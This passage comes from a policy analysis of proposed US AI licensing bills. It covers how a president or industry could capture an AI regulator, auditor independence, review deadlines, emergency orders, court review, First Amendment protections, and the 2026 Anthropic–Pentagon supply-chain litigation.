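FRONTIER's method of appointment also limits the under secretary's independence. Under the Constitution, a department head may appoint only "inferior" officers, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that a superior must be able to review their important decisions. Whoever appoints an officer can normally also dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise. An honest under secretary would therefore be of little help to Larkspur if the Secretary wanted a different decision.

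| Bill | Who picks the head | Dismissal | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | President, with Senate consent | At will | Up to 50 outside title 5, plus employees on loan | No source named in the section creating the office |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | No protection mentioned in the summary | Experts paid above the usual scale | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029, plus fees |
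| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | At will | No special hiring rules | Fees that cover the cost of registering developers |

Funding matters because an agency without its own experts has to rely on the industry's. FRONTIER dropped the earlier draft's budget and special pay, but it would still give the new under secretary only 180 days to write rules for auditors and safety frameworks. Even the earlier draft's $100 million a year was modest, at about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and an authorization only permits Congress to provide the money later.

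MONITOR and SAFE would also keep the regulator inside the Commerce Department. SAFE's sponsors released their draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft gives the largest roles to CAISI and the Commerce Secretary. Under either bill, a regulator without legal protection from dismissal would depend on the Secretary, and through the Secretary on the president.

The Sanders-Casar bill would instead create a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its head would need Senate confirmation and could speak to the president without going through Commerce. But the president can fire any cabinet secretary, so the regulator's higher rank would not make it more independent.

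### When an agency serves the president

Officeholders can capture an agency without issuing a written order. A president can appoint a loyal head, who can promote loyal staff and give unwelcome applications to the slowest reviewers. Career employees notice what happens to colleagues who object. CAISI's staff have already seen officials fire a new director within days of hiring him.

Presidents have tried to use licenses this way before. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon said on a White House tape that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licenses. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's supporters challenged the licenses of the Post company's two stations in Florida. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) eventually renewed both, but by then the company had spent heavily on lawyers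 and its share price had fallen by about half. The FCC's independence may have helped the Post keep its licenses, but it didn't prevent the damage, and a company with less money might have given the president what he wanted.

FRONTIER does little to address this danger. Its conflict-of-interest rules would require verification organizations to be independent "from the artificial intelligence industry" but do not mention independence from officeholders, so an auditor run by a president's former campaign manager could satisfy them. The earlier draft at least called for a study of how the government pressures AI companies over what their products express, but it assigned the study to the Secretary of Commerce, who might be among those applying the pressure.

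### What the law leaves of an independent regulator

For 90 years, the usual answer to this danger was a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this protection for FTC commissioners. Congress later gave similar protection to the heads of other agencies.

The Court has since narrowed that ruling. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being fired at will by the president. It described the 1935 case as covering commissions of experts that do not wield "substantial executive power". A commission that licensed AI models, wrote rules and punished violators would probably not fit that description.

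In 2025, President Trump challenged what remained of the doctrine. In March he dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of misconduct, which left the commission with only Republicans. He also removed members of agencies that handle labor disputes and consumer product safety. In June he fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Senator Graham had cited in 2023 as an example of licensing.

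Lower courts ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but on September 22, 2025, the Supreme Court allowed her removal to stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. Three justices dissented. The Court had already let the labor and consumer product dismissals take effect on an interim basis. At the argument on December 8, 2025, most of the conservative justices seemed ready to side with the president.

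Anyone drafting a removal clause needs to check how much of *Humphrey's Executor* the final judgment leaves in force, and whether courts can still reinstate an official whom the president dismissed unlawfully. It is safest to assume that a president can fire the members of an AI licensing commission. The Court suggested in May 2025 that the Federal Reserve was different because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator could claim neither.

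Presidents can also control a commission without dismissing anyone. An executive order of February 2025 required independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and attorney general. In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told senators that his agency was not independent, and the FCC removed the word "independent" from its website the same day.

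A commission is still worth considering even if the president can fire its members. Congress can require several commissioners to vote on each refusal and publish their votes and reasons. A president who wants Larkspur blocked then has to persuade a majority or publicly dismiss those who disagree, which is riskier than calling one under secretary. Senators can also ask about earlier decisions at each confirmation hearing. But a rule limiting each party to three of five seats does little if the president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

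### Stigler's theory of capture by industry

An agency that resists the president may still serve the companies it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He treated regulation as something that companies want and politicians can supply.

The government can pay a company subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products and stop prices from falling, which the company can't do for itself. Suppose a licensing law keeps Larkspur out of the market, and each of the six existing developers earns an extra $100 million a year. If 60 million subscribers pay that $600 million, each loses $10 a year. A developer will hire lobbyists to protect $100 million, but hardly any subscriber will write a letter to save $10, so politicians, who need campaign money and votes, hear mainly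 from the developers.

Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance business. The theory predicts higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. His findings roughly matched these predictions, but his results for occupational licensing were weaker.

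In another example, the Civil Aeronautics Board approved none of the 79 applications it received between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines. But Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 even though most of the big airlines objected, which is hard to explain with Stigler's theory.

An honest regulator can also look captured. Daniel Carpenter, who later warned with Ezell against copying drug approval for AI, showed this with a mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (2004). A regulator knows more about companies whose products it has already reviewed, so it needs less time to trust their next product. OpenAI's fifth application might therefore win approval faster than Larkspur's first, even if the regulator didn't favor OpenAI.

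### Evidence from hospitals that oppose new hospitals

Certificate-of-need laws resemble an AI license that competitors can oppose. In about 35 states, a health care provider must show that the community needs certain new facilities, beds or equipment before adding them. Existing hospitals can often object, sometimes with their own lawyers and witnesses. Legislators originally passed these laws to control costs, because they feared that hospitals would build too much and then find patients to fill the beds.

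Thomas Stratmann and Jacob Russ (2014) compared states with and without these laws. After adjusting for differences in income, age and health, they found about 99 fewer hospital beds per 100,000 people in states with the laws. They found no increase in free care for poor patients, though supporters had promised one in return for protecting hospitals from competition. The findings fit Stigler's theory, but the study cannot fully rule out that other differences between the states explain them. The Mercatus Center, which published the study, generally favors free markets.

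David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad (2010) had a better natural experiment because in 1996 Pennsylvania abandoned its law limiting new heart surgery programs. New programs opened, and more operations went to better surgeons. This helped patients, but the programs were expensive to set up. They concluded that the benefits and costs roughly canceled out, so the law had done less overall harm than its critics might expect.

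Some evidence favors certificate-of-need laws. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) examined 911,407 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery from 1994 to 1999. The adjusted odds of death were 22% higher in states without these laws. Fewer hospitals performed the operation in states that kept the laws, so each got more practice. A later study using surgeons' own clinical records found no significant difference in deaths. Christopher Conover and James Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 studies of the laws and found the evidence inconclusive on spending, health and access.

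Entry controls can clearly protect existing hospitals, but their effect on patients depends on the service. A similar argument could apply to AI if a few experienced developers handled dangerous models more safely than many new ones would. The incumbents would have to prove this, because they would benefit from the entry controls.

The hospital laws also suggest that a licensing statute could let competitors submit evidence that Larkspur's model is dangerous, but forbid them to argue that the market doesn't need another model. The agency should publish the name of anyone who supplies evidence, except whistleblowers, and check the evidence independently. In June the government acted against Fable 5 after Amazon reported a flaw. Amazon makes its own models but has also invested in Anthropic, so it was probably not acting simply as a rival. Outsiders could judge such cases more easily if they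 could see both the complaint and the government's test.

### A few companies, scarce experts and ready-made bills

The AI industry meets several of Stigler's conditions for regulatory capture. A handful of developers, each with billions of dollars at stake, can organize more easily than millions of customers. The developers also employ many of the people who understand frontier models. An official who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe.

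SAFE's evaluators would face a more ordinary temptation, because they would work inside the companies every day, and people come to like their colleagues and get used to their habits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one power plant. AI evaluators should probably move much more often, perhaps every year, since a developer can release several generations of models in seven years.

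However, AI companies often want different things. Developers who publish their model weights dislike rules that suit developers who don't, and each may gladly report a competitor's failures. These disagreements give the regulator other sources of information. They help less on issues where all the companies agree, such as keeping audits cheap.

Companies also supply much of the policy. OpenAI, for example, wrote a federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology annotated in June 2026. In September, Schiff welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and said he had spent four years learning from "experts, companies and researchers". Lawmakers have to learn from someone, and a company may sincerely want a rule that also benefits it, so it is safer to judge a proposal by its text than by the company's motives.

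The clearest example is Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Hashim describes several parts that would make the regulator weaker than under FRONTIER. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market.

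The draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. Bullock expected this to produce lenient audits, as under the Illinois law. Commerce could never set standards for these evaluators or define a safe model. Because the draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state protections should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

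The critics' main charge was that Anthropic had put its own interests first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Hashim also saw the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious" executive branch, and credited the draft with better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

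The draft is only partly an example of industry capture. In Stigler's classic case, a license keeps out competitors, whereas this draft would mostly have protected developers in general from the government. Anthropic had also just lost two models to an order it considered unfair. A federal judge is the only decision-maker in any of these bills whom the president can't fire, so taking the decision to court is a reasonable defense against political gatekeeping. Forbidding Commerce to set any standard for auditors is much harder to justify on that ground.

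### Whether private auditors remove the gate

Private auditors would not fully solve either problem, because an official would no longer judge models directly but would still decide who may judge them. FRONTIER requires the under secretary to approve "every element" of an auditor's plan. An auditor can also lose its license over a model it verified, so its ability to stay in business depends partly on the same vague standard that applies to models.

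An official who disliked Larkspur's founder could therefore target an auditor that gave the company a good report, without making a formal decision about Larkspur. FRONTIER's expert panels can only advise on issuing and revoking auditors' licenses.

Auditors have good reason to fear even an unproven accusation. In 2002 the Justice Department charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstruction of justice over its work for Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after a huge fraud. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

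The legal immunity FRONTIER gives auditors increases the under secretary's influence. A licensed auditor could not ordinarily be held liable for a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. In cases of death or serious injury, it could be sued only for willful misconduct, and the suit would fail if the auditor had followed its legal duties and the under secretary's guidelines and recommendations. The immunity may attract firms that could never insure against a disaster, but it also makes pleasing the under secretary an auditor's best legal protection and gives a careless auditor less reason to fear lawsuits from the public.

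The under secretary could also help the whole industry by licensing no auditors. Very large developers would not need an assessment until a year after the under secretary first licensed an auditor with capacity to take the work, so without a license that duty would never begin. If the under secretary licensed only one auditor, every very large developer would depend on it. A fixed starting date, with government evaluators filling in if there were too few auditors, would prevent both outcomes.

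The bills differ in how many parties could block a release by Larkspur. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the auditor could create difficulties for the company but could not stop a release. Under MONITOR, both the auditor and the regulator could stop one, and the regulator could influence both decisions if it also licensed the auditors. Anthropic's proposal to let evaluators certify themselves would remove the official's power over auditors, but it would also let almost anyone do the job.

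Auditors were becoming part of the informal system by December, although Congress had still not decided who was qualified to be one. Hashim and colleagues reported that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best evidence on auditors comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors by lottery and paid them from a central fund. A second team rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were 80% less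 likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

Congress could copy much of this. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and a lottery would choose its auditor from those with no conflict of interest. This would prevent Larkspur from shopping for a lenient auditor and officials from assigning it a hostile one. But AI auditors have no measurement as simple as a reading from a chimney, so a second team might disagree with the first even if both were honest. And with only three or four qualified auditors, people would soon know which one each developer was likely to get.

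A board, rather than a single under secretary, could license the auditors. Congress created something similar for accounting in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has five members and inspects the firms that audit listed companies, whose fees provide most of its funding. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the members, must be able to dismiss them at will. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and another chair resigned at its request in 2025. A licensing board could therefore still face political pressure, but requiring several members to vote for a revocation would make it harder to revoke a license quietly.

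Conflict-of-interest rules need to cover officials as well as auditors. The main federal criminal law on such conflicts forbids executive branch employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, but it exempts the president and vice president. A licensing statute could require disclosure when a president's family has invested in an applicant, and could bar auditors from taking money from political parties and campaigns. Rules about past employers are harder to settle. Excluding everyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the last five years would rule out many of the people best able to find a dangerous flaw. A ban on handling a former employer's model would rule out fewer of them.

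Fixed funding would stop Congress or a president from cutting the agency's budget over an unwelcome decision. It wouldn't help if the agency's own head wanted it to fail. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request the next payment. Funding the agency through fees from developers could let them bargain over how it works. Drug companies pay for most of the work of reviewing new drugs in the United States, and every five years they negotiate performance goals with the regulator before Congress renews the fees. An AI regulator should collect its fees by a formula in the statute, without a similar negotiation.

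FRONTIER would also have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report each year on the number of auditors, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. The office would be a useful outside check because its head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. A short amendment could add auditors' independence from officeholders to the report, and require the office to examine every revoked license and a random sample of the assessments. Congress could then see whether the auditors who lost their licenses had done worse work than those who kept them, though the office could not restore a license.

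## Deadlines, emergency orders and appeals

If a regulator denies or revokes Larkspur's license, only a higher official or a court can reverse the decision. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, so a correct ruling a year later is of little use. Larkspur's rights therefore depend on how long each step takes and what the company may do while it waits.

### How 90 days can become 280

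S. 5616, the lapsed U.S. Senate bill, gives the under secretary 90 days to finish a review. But the 90 days start with the "acceptance" of the developer's written notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting one. An official who disliked Larkspur could return its notice three times for small omissions before the 90 days began.

Suppose the official accepts the notice at once but uses all the time allowed. The official takes 90 days to review the model and five more to announce that it is prohibited. Larkspur asks for a re-review, which can take another 95 days. It then appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide. That makes 280 days, or about nine months.

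Neither internal appeal offers Larkspur much protection. The office that prohibited the model would conduct the re-review and choose which new materials Larkspur had to submit. The Secretary may then confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate", which sets no standard. But both appeals are optional. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed people to go straight to court when no statute or agency rule requires them to appeal within the agency first.

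The bill requires the under secretary to explain a prohibition, but not a delay. The office's annual report to Congress would give the number of reviews and their outcomes. A notice that the under secretary never accepted would not lead to a review, so those figures would not have to include it.

Waiting can be very expensive. If Larkspur has reserved 100,000 chips at $2 an hour and cannot use them, 90 days cost:

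100,000 × $2 × 24 × 90 = $432 million

That is about three times the $139 million cost of a 10^26-operation training run at the same price. It is close to a worst case, because a company waiting to release a finished model can use its chips to serve existing customers or train something else. The figure is more realistic for a license to begin training, because the chips may be ready for a run that the company cannot legally start.

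The idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, while S. 5616 caps its civil fine at $1 million a day. A reckless developer might therefore find it cheaper to skip the test and pay the fine than to wait. (Releasing a model that the under secretary has already prohibited is a crime, so that calculation works only before a prohibition.)

### Letting the developer proceed after a missed deadline

S. 5616 does not specify what happens if the review takes longer than 90 days. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that an agency does not automatically lose its power to act when it misses a deadline for which Congress set no penalty. So the under secretary could probably still prohibit Larkspur's model on day 140. If a regulation also required developers to wait for the result, Larkspur would bear all the losses from the government's delay.

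Congress could instead treat silence as approval. The Food and Drug Administration uses this rule for the first human trials of a new drug. A company can usually begin 30 days after the agency receives its application unless the agency orders a hold. An official who wants to stop the company has to sign an order, which the company can then challenge.

There is a serious safety objection to approving applications automatically when a deadline passes. An agency with too few experts would approve models that nobody had examined, and a developer could make this more likely by filing 40,000 pages just before the holidays. A corrupt official could also help a friend simply by ignoring the friend's application until the deadline. If the friend then publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a later order cannot recall them.

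Congress reversed this default for industrial chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer could start making a new chemical after 90 days if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did nothing, which let unexamined chemicals onto the market. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to wait for the EPA to make a finding about each new chemical. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days.

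For AI, the default after the agency misses a deadline could depend on whether the government can undo a mistake. Larkspur could offer the model through its own computers, where it could still shut the model down, but could not publish the weights. This would not suit a model that could do irreversible harm within hours, so the agency could ask a judge for more time by identifying a specific danger and explaining why the work is unfinished. An official who only wanted to stall would have to invent a danger and defend it in court. The judge could grant 30 days at a time.

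The agency's deadline should run from when Larkspur submits its application. The agency could have ten days to list everything missing, and only that list could pause the deadline. The agency could still ask questions later, but they would not extend the deadline.

### Who could issue an emergency order

Ordinary deadlines are too slow for a model that is already helping someone hack into hospitals. S. 5616 has no separate emergency power for such cases. The under secretary's review begins when a company gives notice that it wants to deploy a model, so the bill is poorly suited to dangers that appear months after release.

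The July FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency role. The Secretary would have to find a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and could not base that finding on lawful activity by the federal government. The Secretary also could not base it on information that is publicly available in much the same form, unless the only other source of that information is another general-purpose model. The bill requires public notice and comment for regulations, but that would not protect Larkspur from an order aimed at one company.

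Under the SAFE draft, the same Secretary could halt a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would issue emergency orders. It could order a model slowed instead of shut down, which is useful because it gives officials a smaller measure to try first. But if more than one of these bills passed, Larkspur could win its case against Commerce and still face an order from Homeland Security.

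An emergency clause needs an end date and a prompt hearing as well as a finding. Without an end date, an official can act on weak evidence and never have to produce better evidence. A mistaken order may last until Larkspur's customers have left if the company can't get a prompt hearing. If the final text of any of these bills lacks an end date or a prompt hearing, an amendment should add it.

Aviation law offers a good model. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there really is an emergency. The board must rule on that within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days of learning about the emergency. This process keeps an unsafe airline grounded during the review, while requiring an official who acts out of a grudge to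 justify the emergency to a different agency within a week.

Drug law has another safeguard in that only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval as an imminent hazard, and the Secretary may not delegate that decision. The manufacturer must get a prompt hearing. A similar rule for AI would prevent a deputy from shutting down a model without the Secretary's signature, but it would not stop a hostile Secretary from ordering the shutdown.

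The Constitution guarantees minimum procedural protections even if a statute does not. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but held that he was entitled to a prompt one afterward. The same principle would help Larkspur if it already had a license, but would help less with a first application, because courts more readily protect what a person already has than what they hope to get.

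### Review of arbitrary decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on federal agencies, lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A decision can fail this test if the agency relied on a factor Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave a reason that contradicts its own evidence. Judges don't ask whether they would have made the same choice. Larkspur would probably win if its model scored 12, the limit was 20 and the official still refused the license, but it would probably lose if the standard was "acceptable risk" and the official could cite two worried experts.

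Under the APA, courts can also reject an agency's decision because its stated reason is dishonest. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official explanation was contrived. Proving that usually takes emails or memos that contradict the explanation.

A court can also order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. This is one of Larkspur's few remedies when an official never replies, but it is a weak one. Courts often tolerate long delays when an agency has competing priorities, and they can usually only order a decision, which may be a refusal.

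Emergency court orders also help a developer less under a licensing law than under a law that lets an agency prohibit models. If a judge suspends an order prohibiting Larkspur's model, Larkspur can release it that day, but suspending a refusal to grant a license still leaves Larkspur without one. Even if Larkspur finally wins, the judge normally sends the application back to the agency, which can refuse it again for a better reason. A licensing law should therefore let the court grant temporary permission, with limits such as a ban on publishing the weights.

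Courts may be unable to review a decision under the APA if officials use export controls, as Commerce did against Fable 5 in June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the APA's public comment requirements and its standards for court review. Larkspur could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it could not win merely by showing that Commerce's reasons were bad.

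Congress can also weaken judicial review through careless wording. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fired CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the APA, because the law let the director fire any employee when the director deemed it "necessary or advisable". He could still bring constitutional claims. Government lawyers could make a similar argument about the words "as the Secretary considers appropriate" in S. 5616. Replacing them with "if the evidence supports it" would give judges a standard to apply.

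### Permits for speech

The First Amendment sets much stricter rules when people need official permission to speak. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected, rather than leave the exhibitor to sue. Any ban before the judge's ruling had to be brief.

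This would solve most of Larkspur's problems. The official could not simply wait, and the government would have to pay for the first lawsuit and prove its case.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988) dealt with vague standards. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide whether a newspaper could put its vending boxes on the sidewalk, and on what terms. The Supreme Court allowed the newspaper to challenge the ordinance without applying for a permit. Four of the seven justices who took part reasoned that a publisher might censor itself to please an official with unlimited discretion, and that this would be hard to prove afterward. Larkspur's founder could self-censor for the same reason.

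But these cases would help only if the license regulated expression. The Court limited *Lakewood* to laws closely connected to speech, and later refused to apply all of *Freedman*'s procedures to a neutral permit for events in Chicago's parks. If a license depended on a model's ability to break into computers, a judge might treat it as an ordinary safety rule. Larkspur would have a much better case if the official could refuse a model because of its answers about politics.

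### Whether code and training count as speech

The best precedent for Larkspur also involves an export license. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge held that source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one and struck down the licensing rules because officials had too much discretion and the procedures lacked *Freedman*'s protections.

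That opinion is not binding because the full court withdrew it when agreeing to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code can be protected speech, but that the government may still have good reasons to regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against a website that offered a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech but focused on what it did when someone ran it.

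Publishing model weights is harder to defend as a way of communicating ideas than publishing source code is. People can read source code to learn how a program works, but hardly anyone can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Larkspur could reply that the weights produce essays and answers that people read. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

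Training is further from expression. Larkspur could compare it to buying paper and ink, since in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on both that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. That comparison would help if the government singled out developers for their opinions, but it would be much weaker against a rule that covers every training run above 10^26 operations. A developer that is refused a license to train should therefore not rely on the First Amendment unless it has evidence about the official's motive.

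### Threats against critics

Evidence of motive is central to cases in which officials punish a critic or pressure the critic's business partners. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives of Lloyd's of London that she would overlook some violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group but may not use regulatory power to make others punish it for its views.

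This rule covers a good deal of political gatekeeping, including an official's hint to Larkspur's auditor or cloud provider that working with the company is unwise. It applies whether or not a model counts as speech, because Larkspur's founder is certainly speaking when he mocks the president on television. The rule also predates 2024. *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on Anthropic's side, cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors intimidating notices about books it disliked.

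Larkspur would still have to prove the threat, and a provider that was threatened may not want to testify and annoy the regulator again. Compensation is also uncertain. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the damages claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A court can still order an official to stop even when the official does not have to pay damages.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

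The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested several of these protections in 2026. It concerned government purchasing, not licensing, but it shows how quickly a company can get relief from a court after officials have publicly called it an enemy.

Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

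Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. President Trump acted the next day, before the deadline, which the later court order gives as 5:00 p.m. At 3:47 p.m. he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

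The Pentagon relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed in both on March 9. It challenged the use of section 3252 before Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco. The second law, section 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

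The government argued that the military could not trust a supplier that wanted a say in how it fought. In an internal memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later put more weight on the danger that a future version could contain hidden changes. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the most persuasive version of this argument, that a supplier's control over an important technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier never intends sabotage. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why army contractors should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work, such as a furniture maker's invoices.

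| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the section 3252 designation and the orders of February 27 | 27 |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation | 40 |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | 181 |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation | 210 |
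| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |
| November 20 | The request is still undecided | 266 |

In her final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for years while giving Anthropic high security clearances. It first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public, and Michael complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

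She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, which would have let it correct the government's mistaken claim that it could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government eventually dropped that claim. She found the designation arbitrary too, because Hegseth had not seriously considered less drastic measures, which section 3252 required him to do, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company.

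Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but considered that harm mainly financial and less important than the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war. The judges noted that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had silenced it, and that its refusal might even have brought it customers. Under this reasoning, a company weakens its case for urgent relief if it keeps criticizing the government, even though companies frightened into silence are less likely to sue.

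At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust might be reason enough for the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the supply-chain law or the Constitution, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

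Differences between the laws explain part of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do so and lets officials shorten the usual procedure for urgent national security reasons. But Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

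By late November, nine months after the first announcement, Anthropic had defeated one designation but remained subject to the other. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Larkspur would have some advantages over Anthropic in a dispute about a license. The government has more freedom when it buys software than when it forbids a company to sell to anyone, so a court should examine a license refusal more strictly than a purchasing decision. But the approval tests in most of the bills concern national security, where judges are reluctant to overrule officials. If unpredictability and a lack of trust were enough to justify a refusal, an official could reject any frontier model, since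 all of them are unpredictable to some degree.

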